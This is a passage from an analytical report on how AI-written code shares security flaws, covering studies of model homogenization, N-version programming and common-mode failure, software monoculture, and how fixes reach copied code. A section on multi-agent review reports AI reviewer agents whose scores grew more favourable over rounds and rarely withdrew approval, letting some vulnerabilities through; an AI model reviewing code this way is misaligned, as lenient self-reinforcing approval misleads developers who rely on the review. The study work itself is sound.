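Contest problems specify the correct output exactly, which makes solutions more alike. A developer who asks for an MCP server leaves many more decisions to the model, so the results might vary more. The scores also compare models only with one another, so they do not show whether code written by two people would be less alike.

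Models also tend to choose the same packages. In *ImportSnare* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 recommended scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, in all 100 trials of a code-completion test, and GPT-4o did so in 98. The researchers had set the models to pick their most likely output each time, so each was likely to repeat itself. The agreement between the two models is more informative, although scikit-learn is so widely used that most programmers would probably have chosen it too.

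*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) also found systematic preferences and warns of a feedback loop in which models recommend packages common in their training data, developers publish more code that uses them, and later models learn from that code. Agent projects would then depend on fewer packages, so a malicious release like LiteLLM's could reach more projects, as could a single corrected release.

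### Nine scripts with 17 types of flaw

Similar code can have different flaws, since one missing line can make a program insecure. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, examined the flaws directly. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini the same prompts for three Python scripts that an office worker might want, and got nine scripts. The three tasks were collecting prices from a web page, sending emails to a list of people, and sorting new files into folders.

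Claude Code reviewed the scripts for security flaws and merged its findings into 17 types. Nine types appeared in scripts from all three products, and 14 in scripts from at least two. For example, none of the price collectors properly restricted the addresses they would fetch, the SSRF weakness Mohiuddin found in MCP servers. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the task, not the model.

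The study is too small to establish that different AI models write the same flaws. Each product wrote only one script per prompt, and a second attempt might have had different flaws. Claude Code was the only reviewer, and nobody checked its findings by hand. Some findings, such as code that never runs, are not flaws an attacker could exploit directly.

The instruction to list no more than five flaws per script limits the results further. Claude Code reported 45 findings for nine scripts, so it reached the limit every time, and the scripts may have had many more flaws. The limit also made the three products look alike, because none could have more than 15 findings and their totals of 13, 14 and 12 types are close to that maximum. These totals add up to 39, but the overlap figures imply 40, so there is a small counting error.

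The overlap of nine types is only slightly more than chance would produce. If each product had drawn its 13, 14 or 12 types at random from the list of 17, about 7.6 types would still have appeared in all three. It is more interesting that the list was so short, but its length depends partly on Claude Code, which had to look for "common security vulnerabilities" and then decided which findings were the same.

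The requests may have caused some of the flaws. Kahn and Hastings asked for a script that would visit any web address the user supplied, and a human programmer following that request literally could easily have introduced the same weakness. Microsoft has also built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so it may have used a model similar to ChatGPT's.

### Larger comparisons of AI-written flaws

Kahn and Hastings cite a much larger study by Tihanyi and colleagues, who found flaws in more than 62% of C programs written by nine models. The same types of flaw recurred across models. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), path traversal and injection made up 34.0% of the vulnerabilities in Claude Sonnet 4's Java code and 33.9% of those in GPT-4o's.

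These results show that different models make the same types of mistake, but human programmers make them too. To show homogenization, a study would have to find that, for the same task, two models' programs are more likely to share a flaw than two people's programs.

The number of flaws also varies between models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven AI tools with prompts designed to elicit particular weaknesses. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 98 vulnerabilities and Claude 3 produced 173. IBM's watsonx most often produced code that protected passwords and other credentials badly. These results contradict Kahn and Hastings's finding that no product was safer than the others, but fit the earlier evidence that models are prone to different flaws.

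Flaws are easier to predict within one model than between models. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that each of six recent models repeated its coding habits across different applications, which made its flaws predictable.

### Mistakes that models have in common

Nogueira and colleagues also tested whether programs by different models fail on the same inputs. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share about one failure by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The proportion rose to 71.8% for extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows. Programs by the same model shared the most failures, but the failures of programs by different models were still far from independent.

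In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 programs that coding agents wrote from one specification. They traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. These failures were not necessarily due to the models' habits, because any programmer can fail a hard test. They were also wrong answers rather than security flaws, although many security flaws also involve unusual input.

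Studies of other tasks have found even closer agreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events.

| Task | Similarity between models' errors | Comparison |
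|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 71 models | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they had guessed at random |
| Multiple choice, 349 models | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% if they had guessed at random |
| Forecasting, three models | Correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But random guessing is a low standard for judging that figure, since some wrong answers are written to be tempting. The forecasting study makes a better comparison, with people, although the human figures come from earlier research on different forecasts.

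Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. A multiple-choice question offers far fewer ways to be wrong than a program does, and if the answer key is mistaken, two good models will be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The result for code is more relevant to agents, but Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, and the strongest solved only about 80% of the problems, so it is unclear whether the models that developers now use are becoming more alike or less.

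### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Developers can also have several AI agents write and review code together. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* with nine openly available models from four companies. One agent wrote a Python or C++ program in response to one of 280 security-related prompts. Four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and each scored its readiness to deploy from 1 to 5. The first agent then revised the program, and the process continued for five rounds.

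The reviews reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to 50%. The researchers then looked only at programs with an average score of at least 3, because flaws in these had got past the reviewers. In this group, however, several types of vulnerability became more common over the rounds, including unsafe redirection, where a website sends visitors to an address that an outsider chose, and log injection, which lets an outsider add false entries to a program's records. Both increased in code from several different models.

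The reviewers' scores converged and tended to become more favourable from round to round, and reviewers rarely withdrew approval once they had given it. The increase is partly due to more programs passing the threshold as the reviewers became more generous. The increase does not mean that the final code was more dangerous overall than the first drafts.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried three models in every combination of writer and reviewers. The same blind spots persisted, which is better evidence for homogenization than the overlap Kahn and Hastings found. Most developers would still be better off with the reviews, which removed up to half of the vulnerabilities. But the remaining ones are less varied, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in one project may find it in many others. The researchers suggest this danger for independent projects but did not test any. They also designed their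 prompts to expose weaknesses and relied on an automated scanner to detect flaws.

### Whether reviewers remove the flaws

Evidence on human review is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that developers merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026. The rate for human-written pull requests was about 14%, so by this measure developers now review AI-written code about as often as human-written code.

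*Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for most of it. One such group, which the study calls "fleet operators", had a review rate below 30%. Comments per thousand lines of code also fell for all pull requests, AI-assisted or not. Both studies cover periods before the sixfold rise in agents' pull requests had ended, and reviewers may not have been able to keep up.

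Code review does not necessarily remove flaws. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports Duma and colleagues' finding that people often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. In the 278,790 review conversations covered by *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviews of human-written code were more likely to prompt a change than reviews that involved an AI agent. A controlled experiment cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

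Some developers leave the review to AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies 2.83 million pull requests written by agents, mostly in 2025, and finds that at least 8.8% received an AI review. In 84% of those cases, the reviewer was the same product that wrote the code. Ganesh and colleagues' research suggests that such a reviewer is likely to miss some of the mistakes in the code, but that a different company's model would often miss them too.

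Companies may be more careful. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Either reviewers were catching more problems or the agents were introducing more. These firms probably have stricter rules than someone who publishes an MCP server alone. Robbes and colleagues found that new projects had fewer contributors than older ones, so many new projects may have nobody else to review the code.

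### Newer models and safer defaults

The argument for homogenization looks weaker if newer models write fewer flaws. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) had models fix real problems reported on GitHub. Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, introduced 135 vulnerabilities in about 21,000 fixes, while human developers introduced 12 in theirs. GPT-5.4 nano, a small but much newer OpenAI model, introduced three in a subset of 2,294, while developers introduced two. Llama would have introduced about 15 in a set of that size at its overall rate, but the subset came from fewer projects and may not be typical.

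The difference between three and two is far too small to rank the newer model against human developers. The researchers also looked only at files in which at least two of three scanners had reported new flaws, so they may have missed many flaws in other files. Only one researcher checked each report by hand. Still, the gap between models suggests that the flaws in AI-written code are not an inevitable result of learning from human code. Some models also resist bad examples, as six did in *SoK* (2025), though such examples had much larger effects in the ETH experiment's C and C++ tasks.

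It is harder to show that models improve in general. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compares eight models and cautions that they differ in training data and other features as well as age. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The models produced the flaw that a prompt was designed to elicit in 8.5% of cases on one and 20.7% on another.

Similarity between models can also spread good practices. If a widely used model starts writing parameterized queries without being asked, developers who have never heard of SQL injection will get safer code, and no maintainer has to find them or persuade them to upgrade. OX Security wanted the same advantage from a safer default in the MCP SDKs, but a coding model affects far more kinds of software than an SDK does. Claude Code is present in about half of the new projects in Robbes's sample, so a single company could make a noticeable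 difference.

A safer default works best for flaws with a standard remedy, such as SQL injection or using pickle to load untrusted messages. It helps less with a project's own rules, such as who may see a borrower's record. As models improve, the flaws they share may therefore become less common, and those that remain may be more specific to each project and less likely to recur elsewhere. Researchers could test this by repeatedly giving old and new models the same request for an MCP server, giving it to human programmers too, and counting how often two programs have the same flaw.

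## Common-mode failure and the arguments over software diversity

A count of the flaws two programs share is hard to interpret without knowing how often separately written programs have the same flaw. Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s when deciding how far to trust software in aircraft and nuclear reactors. They found that programmers who never communicate still tend to make mistakes in the same places.

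### Spare parts and shared mistakes

An aircraft may have three copies of a critical part. If each copy fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one flight in a billion. But a single cause can disable all three, which engineers call common-mode failure. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

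Extra copies help even less with software, because software fails through mistakes in its design or code, and every copy has the same mistakes. In 1978 researchers proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer.

Software diversity was meant to provide a level of reliability that testing cannot establish. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), engineers need about 4,600 test cases in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 cases. For once in a million, they would need 4.6 million. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, so testing each program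 briefly would be enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either, and that the reasons for assuming it are too weak.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed that programs written by independent teams do not generally fail independently. Its model concerns the inputs to a program, but the same calculation works for programming tasks.

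Let *d* be the difficulty of a task, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team gets it wrong. If two teams work separately on that task, both get it wrong with probability *d*². Averaged over all tasks, the chance that both err is:

E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

E means the average, and the variance Var(*d*) measures how much difficulty differs between tasks. The first term on the right is the product of the two teams' average error rates. If tasks differ in difficulty, the variance is positive, so the teams fail together at a higher rate than this product.

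Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, like adding up a borrower's fines, and 10% are hard, like deciding which files an agent may open:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | One team errs | Both teams err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average over all tasks | | 0.068 | 0.0254 |

If the two teams' errors were independent, both teams would get the same task wrong 0.46% of the time (6.8% × 6.8%). The true rate is about 5.5 times higher, even though the teams share no code and have never met. When one team gets a task wrong, there is a 74% chance that the task was hard, so the chance that the other team also got it wrong rises from 6.8% to 37%.

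The gap grows quickly with the number of teams. In the model, ten teams would all get the same task wrong about once in 10,000 tasks, compared with about once in 470 billion if their errors were independent. An investigator who multiplied the error rates of ten agent projects would therefore conclude that a flaw in all ten must have been copied, even though the task might just have been hard. The model counts any two errors on the same task as a joint failure, even if the errors differ, so projects would share exactly the same flaw less often than these figures suggest.

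Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and also worked with invented figures. In one example, programs failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designers wanted a system that failed less than once in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but the model required 17. Voting can even raise the failure rate. If 60% of programmers mishandle an input, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority vote among three programs fails 64.8% of the time.

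### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. A task may be hard with one method and easy with another. If *a* and *b* are the difficulties of a task under the two methods, the chance that both teams err is:

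E[*ab*] = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both methods and negative if the tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has the same mix of easy and hard tasks as before:

| Tasks that are hard for each method | Both teams err |
|---|---|
| The same 10% | 2.5% |
| Half of them the same | 1.4% |
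| None the same | 0.23% |
| Prediction from independence | 0.46% |

In theory, then, versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system, because engineers do not know in advance which tasks will be hard for each method. The second method may also be worse overall, in which case a team might get a more reliable system by using the first method twice.

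An AI model can be treated as one of these methods. Programs that two developers write with the same AI model tend to fail on the same tasks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Using different AI models reduces these shared failures only if the models tend to fail on different tasks.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a small anti-missile program in Pascal from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

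Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a single set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random cases and compared all 241 results from each case with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, just under 1%. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

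The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

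Voting still helped on average, with single programs failing in 0.07% of cases and groups of three in 0.004%. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment did not follow their method properly. They said that the task was small, the students followed no required development process, and the testing and the rules keeping programmers apart were inadequate. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

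Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that:

- They had followed the published description of the method, and both studies used small programs.
- The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs.
- Some students were 3,000 miles apart, and every correlated failure involved programs from both universities.
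- The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had never tested statistically whether their programs failed independently.

Their best evidence was a later experiment with 20 programs from four universities. A group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed it and also rejected independence. All these experiments, including the critics', used students, which remained a weakness. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others.

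### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have started experimenting with them.

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agent systems running 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

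Many agents made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle. They calculated the circle that passes through all three, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

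Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy because voting in groups of three reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. More than half of the single programs never failed, so a developer who could identify one of them would not need voting.

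Nogueira and colleagues are more sceptical. On their programming-contest problems, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with a vote among three and 0.91 with a vote among five. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. All twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with further versions of their own code. But even the best pair of models was less reliable (0.97) than its stronger member alone (0.98).

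The two studies differ mostly in what they compare voting with. Voting is better than picking a program at random but often worse than picking the best one, and developers may not know which is best. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

Even if diverse programs failed independently, security would improve less than reliability. Tests choose inputs at random, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs that cause a failure, so a flaw that affects 419 inputs in a million can be as dangerous as one that affects half of them. Voting also cannot undo every kind of harm, since an outsider who can run code in one of three programs may steal data before the vote. Most agent projects run separately, without voting, so diversity between them matters only because it limits how many an attacker can reach with one flaw.

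### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied a similar argument to Microsoft, whose operating systems ran on nearly all personal computers. The trade association that published the report wanted action against Microsoft's dominance. The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly everyone uses the same operating system.
2. Software that complex inevitably has flaws, and every computer that runs it has the same ones.
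3. The computers are connected, so an attack that works on one can spread to the others.
4. One flaw can therefore cause failures everywhere at once, and the remedy is a mixture of operating systems.

The seven authors compared this with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crops if every field has the same variety. EDRi, a European digital rights organisation, reported that they also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer's employer, the security company @stake, dismissed him over the report, saying he had not obtained the company's approval.

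The first step is uncertain for agents, since nobody has counted the packages that the main frameworks share. The second is true by definition of any package that several projects install in the same version. The third depends on the flaw. For example, the flaw in LangChain's core package affected only some LangChain programs, so an attacker could not simply move from one to the next.

The remedy in the fourth step is the most doubtful, because separate teams also fail together. Suppose 50 projects need the same security check, and its difficulty is unknown but follows the earlier example, so there is a 90% chance that it is easy and a 10% chance that it is hard. The projects can either install one shared library or each write their own version:

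| | One shared library | 50 versions, independent failures | 50 versions, Eckhardt and Lee's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed projects | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance that at least one is flawed | 6.8% | 97% | 67% |
| Chance that at least half are flawed | 6.8% | Almost zero | 5.6% |
| Chance that all 50 are flawed | 6.8% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Diversity does not change the average number of flawed projects. If failures were independent, it would almost eliminate the risk of a widespread failure, as Geer and colleagues hoped. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, it reduces the chance that at least half of the projects are flawed only from 6.8% to 5.6%. When that happens, diversity still leaves roughly half of the projects unaffected instead of none, and an attack on one flawed version may not work on another.

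The table also supports the reply that diversity adds flaws of its own. At least one of several separate versions probably has a flaw, and people have to find each flaw separately, whereas a single reviewer can examine a shared library for everyone.

Shared code should therefore get more scrutiny, but having more users does not guarantee more reviewers, as the long life of LangChain's flaw shows.

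Shared code is also cheaper to defend, because one company can pay for a thorough review that 50 small projects could not afford. Writing separate versions may also mean giving up other safeguards. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus accepted the drawbacks and used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340.

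A shared product can also vary from one computer to the next. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make virus and worm attacks harder, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication" (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). He was right that Microsoft had accepted the value of diversity, but the company had added some without giving up its market share. Scrambling mainly stops attacks that depend on where code or data is in memory. It would not stop SQL injection or protect a server that runs code from any pickle file it receives.

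### One repair or fifty

The benefit of repairing shared code once depends on how the projects share it. Suppose 50 projects install a library and another 50 have pasted its code into their own files. When someone discovers a flaw, the library's maintainers publish a warning and a corrected release on the same day. To use invented rates, each week a quarter of the library users who still have the flaw install the new release, but only 5% of the projects with pasted code that still have it make the repair, because many of their developers don't know that the warning applies to them.

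| Weeks after the release | Library users still vulnerable | Projects with pasted code still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 12 | 39 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 18 |

The projects that use the library remain vulnerable for a total of 200 project-weeks, and those that pasted the code for 1,000. Both groups began with the same flaw in 50 places, so pasting the code created a monoculture that a single repair could not fix. The pasted copies would also gain little of the protection that diversity offers, since an attack on the original code would probably work on most of them.

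The library's advantage depends on how quickly its maintainers release a fix. If they publish the warning several weeks before the fix, all 50 projects that use the library remain vulnerable until the fix is released, which adds 50 project-weeks for each week of delay. Meanwhile, the projects with pasted code can repair their own copies at the usual 5% a week. With a 16-week delay the totals are equal, and with a longer one the pasted code is safer. A project that depends on an abandoned library may therefore be better off copying the code, provided that someone on the project maintains it.

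Uniformity does the most harm when the new release is itself harmful. If attackers published a malicious version of the library and it stayed available for a week, about 12 of the 50 projects that use the library would install it, assuming the same weekly update rate, and none of the projects with pasted code would. If the registry removed it after three hours, an average of about 0.25 projects would install it. Each infection is worse than an unrepaired flaw, because an attacker may never find a vulnerable project but has already reached every project that installs the malware.

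## How repairs reach copied code

The weekly repair rates in the 50-project example were only illustrative. Researchers who studied real copies found that many never get the fix made to the original, or get it more than a year later. Often the owner does not know the copy needs fixing.

### Why scanners miss copies

Suppose the library's developer copied a date-parsing file from another project into the loans agent, and someone later finds a flaw in the original. The CVE lists the original project and its affected versions. A dependency scanner checks the agent's package list for that project, finds no match and raises no alert.

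A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal record of a program's components and how they relate to one another. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) note in *Did You Forkget It?* that a US executive order promotes SBOMs, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act holds manufacturers responsible for the security of the software they reuse. But a tool that compiles an SBOM from package lists will leave out a pasted file. The developer can add the file by hand only if someone knows where it came from.

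Developers seldom record where copied code came from. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* examines 690,500 copying events and finds a usable record of the origin in 4.3% of them and of the exact version in 2.0%. Nearly 29% of the events were coincidental matches, such as generated files, for which nobody would note an origin, and excluding them raises the 4.3% to about 6% at most. Even developers who vendored a whole package recorded its origin only 10.5% of the time. The Point Cloud Library's copy of code from zlib, a data-compression library, kept a known flaw for nearly nine years.

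Forks are easier to trace because Git preserves the history they share with the original. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, can list a project's vulnerable commits, but only those from the upstream repository. Each commit that a fork's owner adds has a new identifier that OSV does not contain. PANDA, a platform for analysing programs, began as a fork of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware. PANDA inherited a severe flaw that QEMU's developers later fixed, and searching OSV for PANDA's newer commits would not have revealed it.

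Agent skills offer even less to search. According to Zhu and colleagues, they usually have no version history, dependency list or record of origin.

### How many copies get the fix

Lefeuvre and colleagues traced flaws through Software Heritage, a public archive of source code that stores each commit once and links it to every repository that contains it. They started with 7,162 repositories with a history of known flaws and found 2.2 million forks that also contained vulnerable commits. In about 1.7 million of these forks, the newest version still lacked a fix. Most were probably abandoned or never used, since only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and more than ten forks.

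The researchers then selected active, popular forks with severe flaws and checked 195 combinations of a fork and a flaw by hand. The fix was missing in 135 (69%), and in the other 60 the owners had already made an equivalent repair. The researchers checked only combinations that their program had flagged, and one fork accounted for 100 of the 195, so the 69% is not the share of all forks that lack fixes. When they wrote to the owners about the missing fixes, they received 13 replies, four of which said the flaw did not apply. If those replies are typical, fewer than half of the 195 combinations were real, unrepaired flaws.

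*File-Level Copying* reports that 47% to 84% of copies were repaired. The lower figure counts only copies that later received the exact upstream fix, while the upper figure counts any later edit to the vulnerable file, which may have had nothing to do with the flaw. The median delay between the upstream fix and the edit was 640 days, excluding copies that were never edited. Only 44% of vendored copies received the exact fix, compared with 71% of copies made while syncing a fork with its original.

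A fix for a single flaw can fail to reach most copies of the code. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) describes a file whose developers fixed a flaw in May 2018 by changing one line. More than two years later, 3,767 projects had a vulnerable version, 21 had the fixed one, and the status of another 2,361 was unclear. Many of the vulnerable projects were old forks that nobody seemed to maintain, but some were recent forks that people were still using.

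Active maintenance shortens the delay before repairs reach copied code but does not remove it. Neovim, a text editor, is a long-running fork of Vim whose developers regularly adopt Vim's changes. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) reports a median delay of 37 days, and more than a quarter of security patches took over three months. Cryptocurrency developers have a financial reason to patch quickly, but *BlockScope* (2022) shows that within 200 days, four of six Bitcoin forks had released less than 20% of the patches studied.

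*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 actively maintained forks of popular projects. It traced 33,767 changes that reached other members of a fork family. Half of these reached all their destinations within about three days of being written, but one in ten took more than 50 days. The forks' owners caused most of the delay, since 73% of the total time passed after the original project had accepted the change. These times don't include changes that never arrived.

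Fixes made in a fork can also fail to reach the original project or other forks. The researchers examined 153 security-related changes made by a fork's developers that seemed to be missing elsewhere in the family. They judged the other project to be exposed in 83 cases. Some of these cases involved weaknesses in how a project built its software, which may matter less than flaws in the software itself.

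None of these figures is specific to agents. For AI projects, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) finds pull requests addressing a vulnerable package in only nine of 52 projects. Some of the other 43 may have updated the packages in routine upgrades. But these were declared dependencies, which a scanner can check, so the projects are unlikely to do better with pasted code.

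### Searching for vulnerable copies

A detector of vulnerable clones starts from a known flaw and its fix, and searches other projects for the flawed code. It also has to tell vulnerable copies from repaired ones. Researchers measure its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and its recall, the share of the flaws that it finds.

VUDDY (2017) is an early tool for finding copies of vulnerable code. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of security tools, reports that VUDDY can process a billion lines of code in under 15 hours. VUDDY takes the old version of a function that a fix changed, removes the comments, replaces details such as variable names with placeholders and computes a fingerprint. It then looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. A repaired copy has a different fingerprint, so VUDDY raises few false alarms. But adding one unrelated line to a vulnerable copy also changes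 its fingerprint, so VUDDY misses that copy.

*Enhancing Code Vulnerability Detection via Vulnerability-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that VUDDY had a precision of 84.6% on one type of memory flaw, but a recall of only 1.25%. The test was hard for VUDDY because it can find only copies of flaws it already has on file.

Most copies of flawed code have been altered. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Recurring Vulnerability Detection*, collected 4,569 cases in which a known flaw had recurred. Only 28% were exact copies (Type 1), and 63% had whole lines added, removed or changed (Type 3). Every detector they tested did worse on Type 3. Their own detector, AntMan, follows the data involved in the flaw through the program, ignores unrelated lines, and uses a language model trained on code to compare the results. It had a precision of 84% and a recall of 85%. These figures are probably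 inflated, because the researchers designed AntMan after studying the earlier detectors' mistakes on the same 4,569 cases, but it also did better than the others on a separate set.

*VulPA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched 26 Java applications for flaws similar to 34 CVEs. It found 90 new ones, with 23.7% false alarms, while seven existing tools together found 13. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and Nguyen, 2025) relies more directly on a language model. It retrieves functions that resemble a known vulnerable one, and the model then judges whether each still has the flaw. VulCoCo outperformed earlier detectors, but the test used artificial clones that the researchers had made.

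*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test for agents. The researchers first examined 251 published flaws in 18 AI projects and found that the same kinds recurred in software with similar functions. For example, 11 flaws in seven projects allowed server-side request forgery. Many such flaws are not copies, so a clone detector would miss them. The researchers therefore gave three tools eight published flaws as examples and had them search 20 AI projects for similar ones.

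| Detector | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUDDY | One type of memory flaw | 85% | 1% |
| AntMan | 4,569 recurring flaws | 84% | 85% |
| InfraScope, built by Dong and colleagues | 20 AI projects | 77% | 35% |
| Claude Code | The same 20 | 39% | 36% |
| Vulnhalla, a code scanner with a language model | The same 20 | 38% | 14% |

Claude Code found 25 flaws in 64 reports, and InfraScope found 24 in 31, so a maintainer would waste far less time on InfraScope's false alarms. Each missed about two-thirds of the 69 flaws that the researchers counted. The three tools' correct reports add up to 59, so at least ten of the 69 must have come from elsewhere. There may be others that nobody has found, so true recall is probably lower. Several of InfraScope's false alarms concerned features that are supposed to run a user's code. A detector can easily recognise code that does this,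 but someone has to know who may use the feature before calling it a flaw.

### AI audits and AI repairs of agents

An auditor can also examine an agent without starting from a known flaw. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for five popular open-source coding agents and found 44 flaws, 12 of which have CVEs so far. Its program ran each agent for about 40 minutes and counted only flaws it could trigger, which removes most false alarms. On LangFlow, it confirmed 11 flaws, compared with three for an earlier testing tool and none for a tool that reads the code without running it. Such audits can find both copied flaws and independent mistakes, but nobody knows how many they miss.

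Coding agents can also write repairs, but they do less well on flaws specific to AI software. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a repair agent and a model on their 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. A repair had to block several versions of the attack and keep the software working. The average first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower than for ordinary flaws.

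Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category of flaw, such as running database queries that a model wrote or displaying a model's output. These zeros are weaker evidence than the average because the two categories contain only seven and four flaws. An agent that repaired one flaw in five would still repair none of the four display flaws about 41% of the time. Stronger models have also come out since the test. Still, incomplete repairs are especially dangerous in code that people copy, because the owners of the copies may adopt them and assume the flaw is fixed.

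### Remedies and the evidence for them

A safer upstream default protects people who copy the code later but does not fix existing copies. The best evidence for this protection is indirect, since nobody has compared a project's copies from before and after such a change. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents tend to follow the code around them, so correcting a widely copied example may also improve the code that agents write next to it.

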